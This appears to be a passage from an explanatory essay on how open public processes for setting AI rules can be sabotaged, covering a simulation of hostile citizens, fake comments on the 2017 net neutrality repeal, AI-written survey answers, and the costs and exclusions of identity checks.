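An open process risks attracting people who want to sabotage it. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to see how much sabotage their process could withstand. Developers held half the committee's seats, and citizens drawn by lot held the rest.

In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens proposed provisions, each either harmful or harmless. In one kind of attack, hostile citizens made harmful proposals 90% of the time, while honest citizens made them by mistake 5% of the time. Honest committee members judged a proposal correctly 85% of the time, and hostile members voted the wrong way 95% of the time. A proposal needed half the votes to pass. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless.

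The process held up when half the citizens were hostile. Since the committee's citizens come from the same population, it then has about 12.5 hostile members on average, and the remaining 75% act in good faith. A harmful proposal gets about

0.95 × 12.5 + 0.15 × 37.5 = 17.5

votes, well short of the 25 it needs. With 22 hostile members, it would get about 25 and pass roughly half the time.

The margin disappears quickly. When 60% of citizens were hostile, 98% of the provisions in the typical run were still harmless, but more than a quarter of the runs failed, probably because the simulation draws the committee only once and the lottery sometimes gives hostile citizens too many seats.

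In another attack, hostile citizens flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested. By the same measure, the process could withstand this attack when up to 80% of citizens were hostile, but it became very slow. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and the 20 new proposals already filled that capacity. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

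In the simulation, constitutions are protected from hostile citizens mostly because the developers are assumed to be honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, the typical constitution was entirely harmless if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% harmless if they held half, and entirely harmful if they held a quarter. But a committee with 75% developers can outvote its citizens on everything. The simulation doesn't test whether the public can protect a constitution from the developers, which is what critics of private power want to know.

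Other assumptions make the result look better than it might be in practice. Hostile citizens never coordinate, although in real campaigns they do. Honest members seem to make their mistakes independently, but a harmful rule worded well enough to fool one of them will probably fool others. Every provision has a correct label, harmful or harmless, whereas people often disagree about which it is. Beltoft and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on such assumptions, and they haven't yet tried the process with real people.

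### Fake participants

Unlike the simulated saboteurs, who have only one identity each, real ones can invent as many as they like. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million comments against the rule, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. A 19-year-old student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments supporting the rule under invented names.

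The regulator wasn't holding a vote, so the fake comments didn't decide the question. But anyone who counted them all to learn what Americans thought would mostly have measured the work of a few campaigners.

Those comments were fairly crude, and AI can now write better ones cheaply. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks designed to catch bots and cost about five cents per survey. If 1,000 real people answered a survey and opposed a rule by 520 to 480, adding 41 fake answers in favor would reverse the result for about $2.

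Real participants also use AI. About a third of the paid Prolific participants surveyed by Zhang, Xu and Alvero said they had used a chatbot to help answer open-ended survey questions. This matters for any method that relies on people's written reasons. If a company uses such answers to learn how its chatbot should behave, some of them may reflect that chatbot's output rather than the participants' own views.

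Group-aware consensus is designed to protect minorities, but it can also be easier to attack. It multiplies the levels of agreement in each opinion group, so a statement with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If fake accounts vote alike and the software puts them in a third group with 5% agreement, the score falls to 0.04. A few dozen accounts could then in effect veto a rule that nearly everyone supports.

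Random selection is the best defence against fake replies, because an attacker can't choose to receive an invitation. If a hospital posts single-use codes to 2,000 randomly chosen residents, someone with a million fake accounts still has no code. In an open call, the organiser can look for new arguments instead of counting replies, so that repeating an argument adds nothing. The organiser still has to read the replies, though, and AI can word every copy differently.

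People can also make false claims of manipulation to discredit a result, and Ovadya and colleagues recommend asking how well a process would withstand them. A company that dislikes a result, for example, could blame bots and discard the answers it finds suspicious. Companies should therefore say in advance what will count as a fake response, let someone independent remove the fakes, and publish the result with and without them.

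### The price of identity checks

The obvious way to stop people from answering many times is to ask for identification. If each check cost $1, checking would add $1,000 to the cost of a survey of 1,000 people, which most organisers could afford. Checking all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would cost $1.2 billion.

Identity checks also exclude real people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as an immigrant without legal status or a nurse who wants to criticise her own hospital, have documents but also have good reasons not to show them.

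An identity check that keeps out real people can reverse a survey's result, just as fake answers can. Suppose a check excludes 10% of the public, 80% of whom oppose a rule, while 48% of everyone else opposes it. True opposition is 51.2%, but the survey would show 48%. Identity checks also can't stop someone with a valid passport from pasting in a chatbot's answer.

A hospital can avoid much of this problem because it already knows who its patients are. It can send them codes through an independent survey firm, so that managers see the answers but not the names. Nurses can help patients who have no fixed address. A chatbot company can hire an independent pollster to recruit a random sample and keep the names private, and have interviewers visit people who lack documents or internet access. But no check on an open call to the whole world is likely to be both cheap and fair, so the company should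 use the answers as a source of ideas and not report what percentage of people supported each one.
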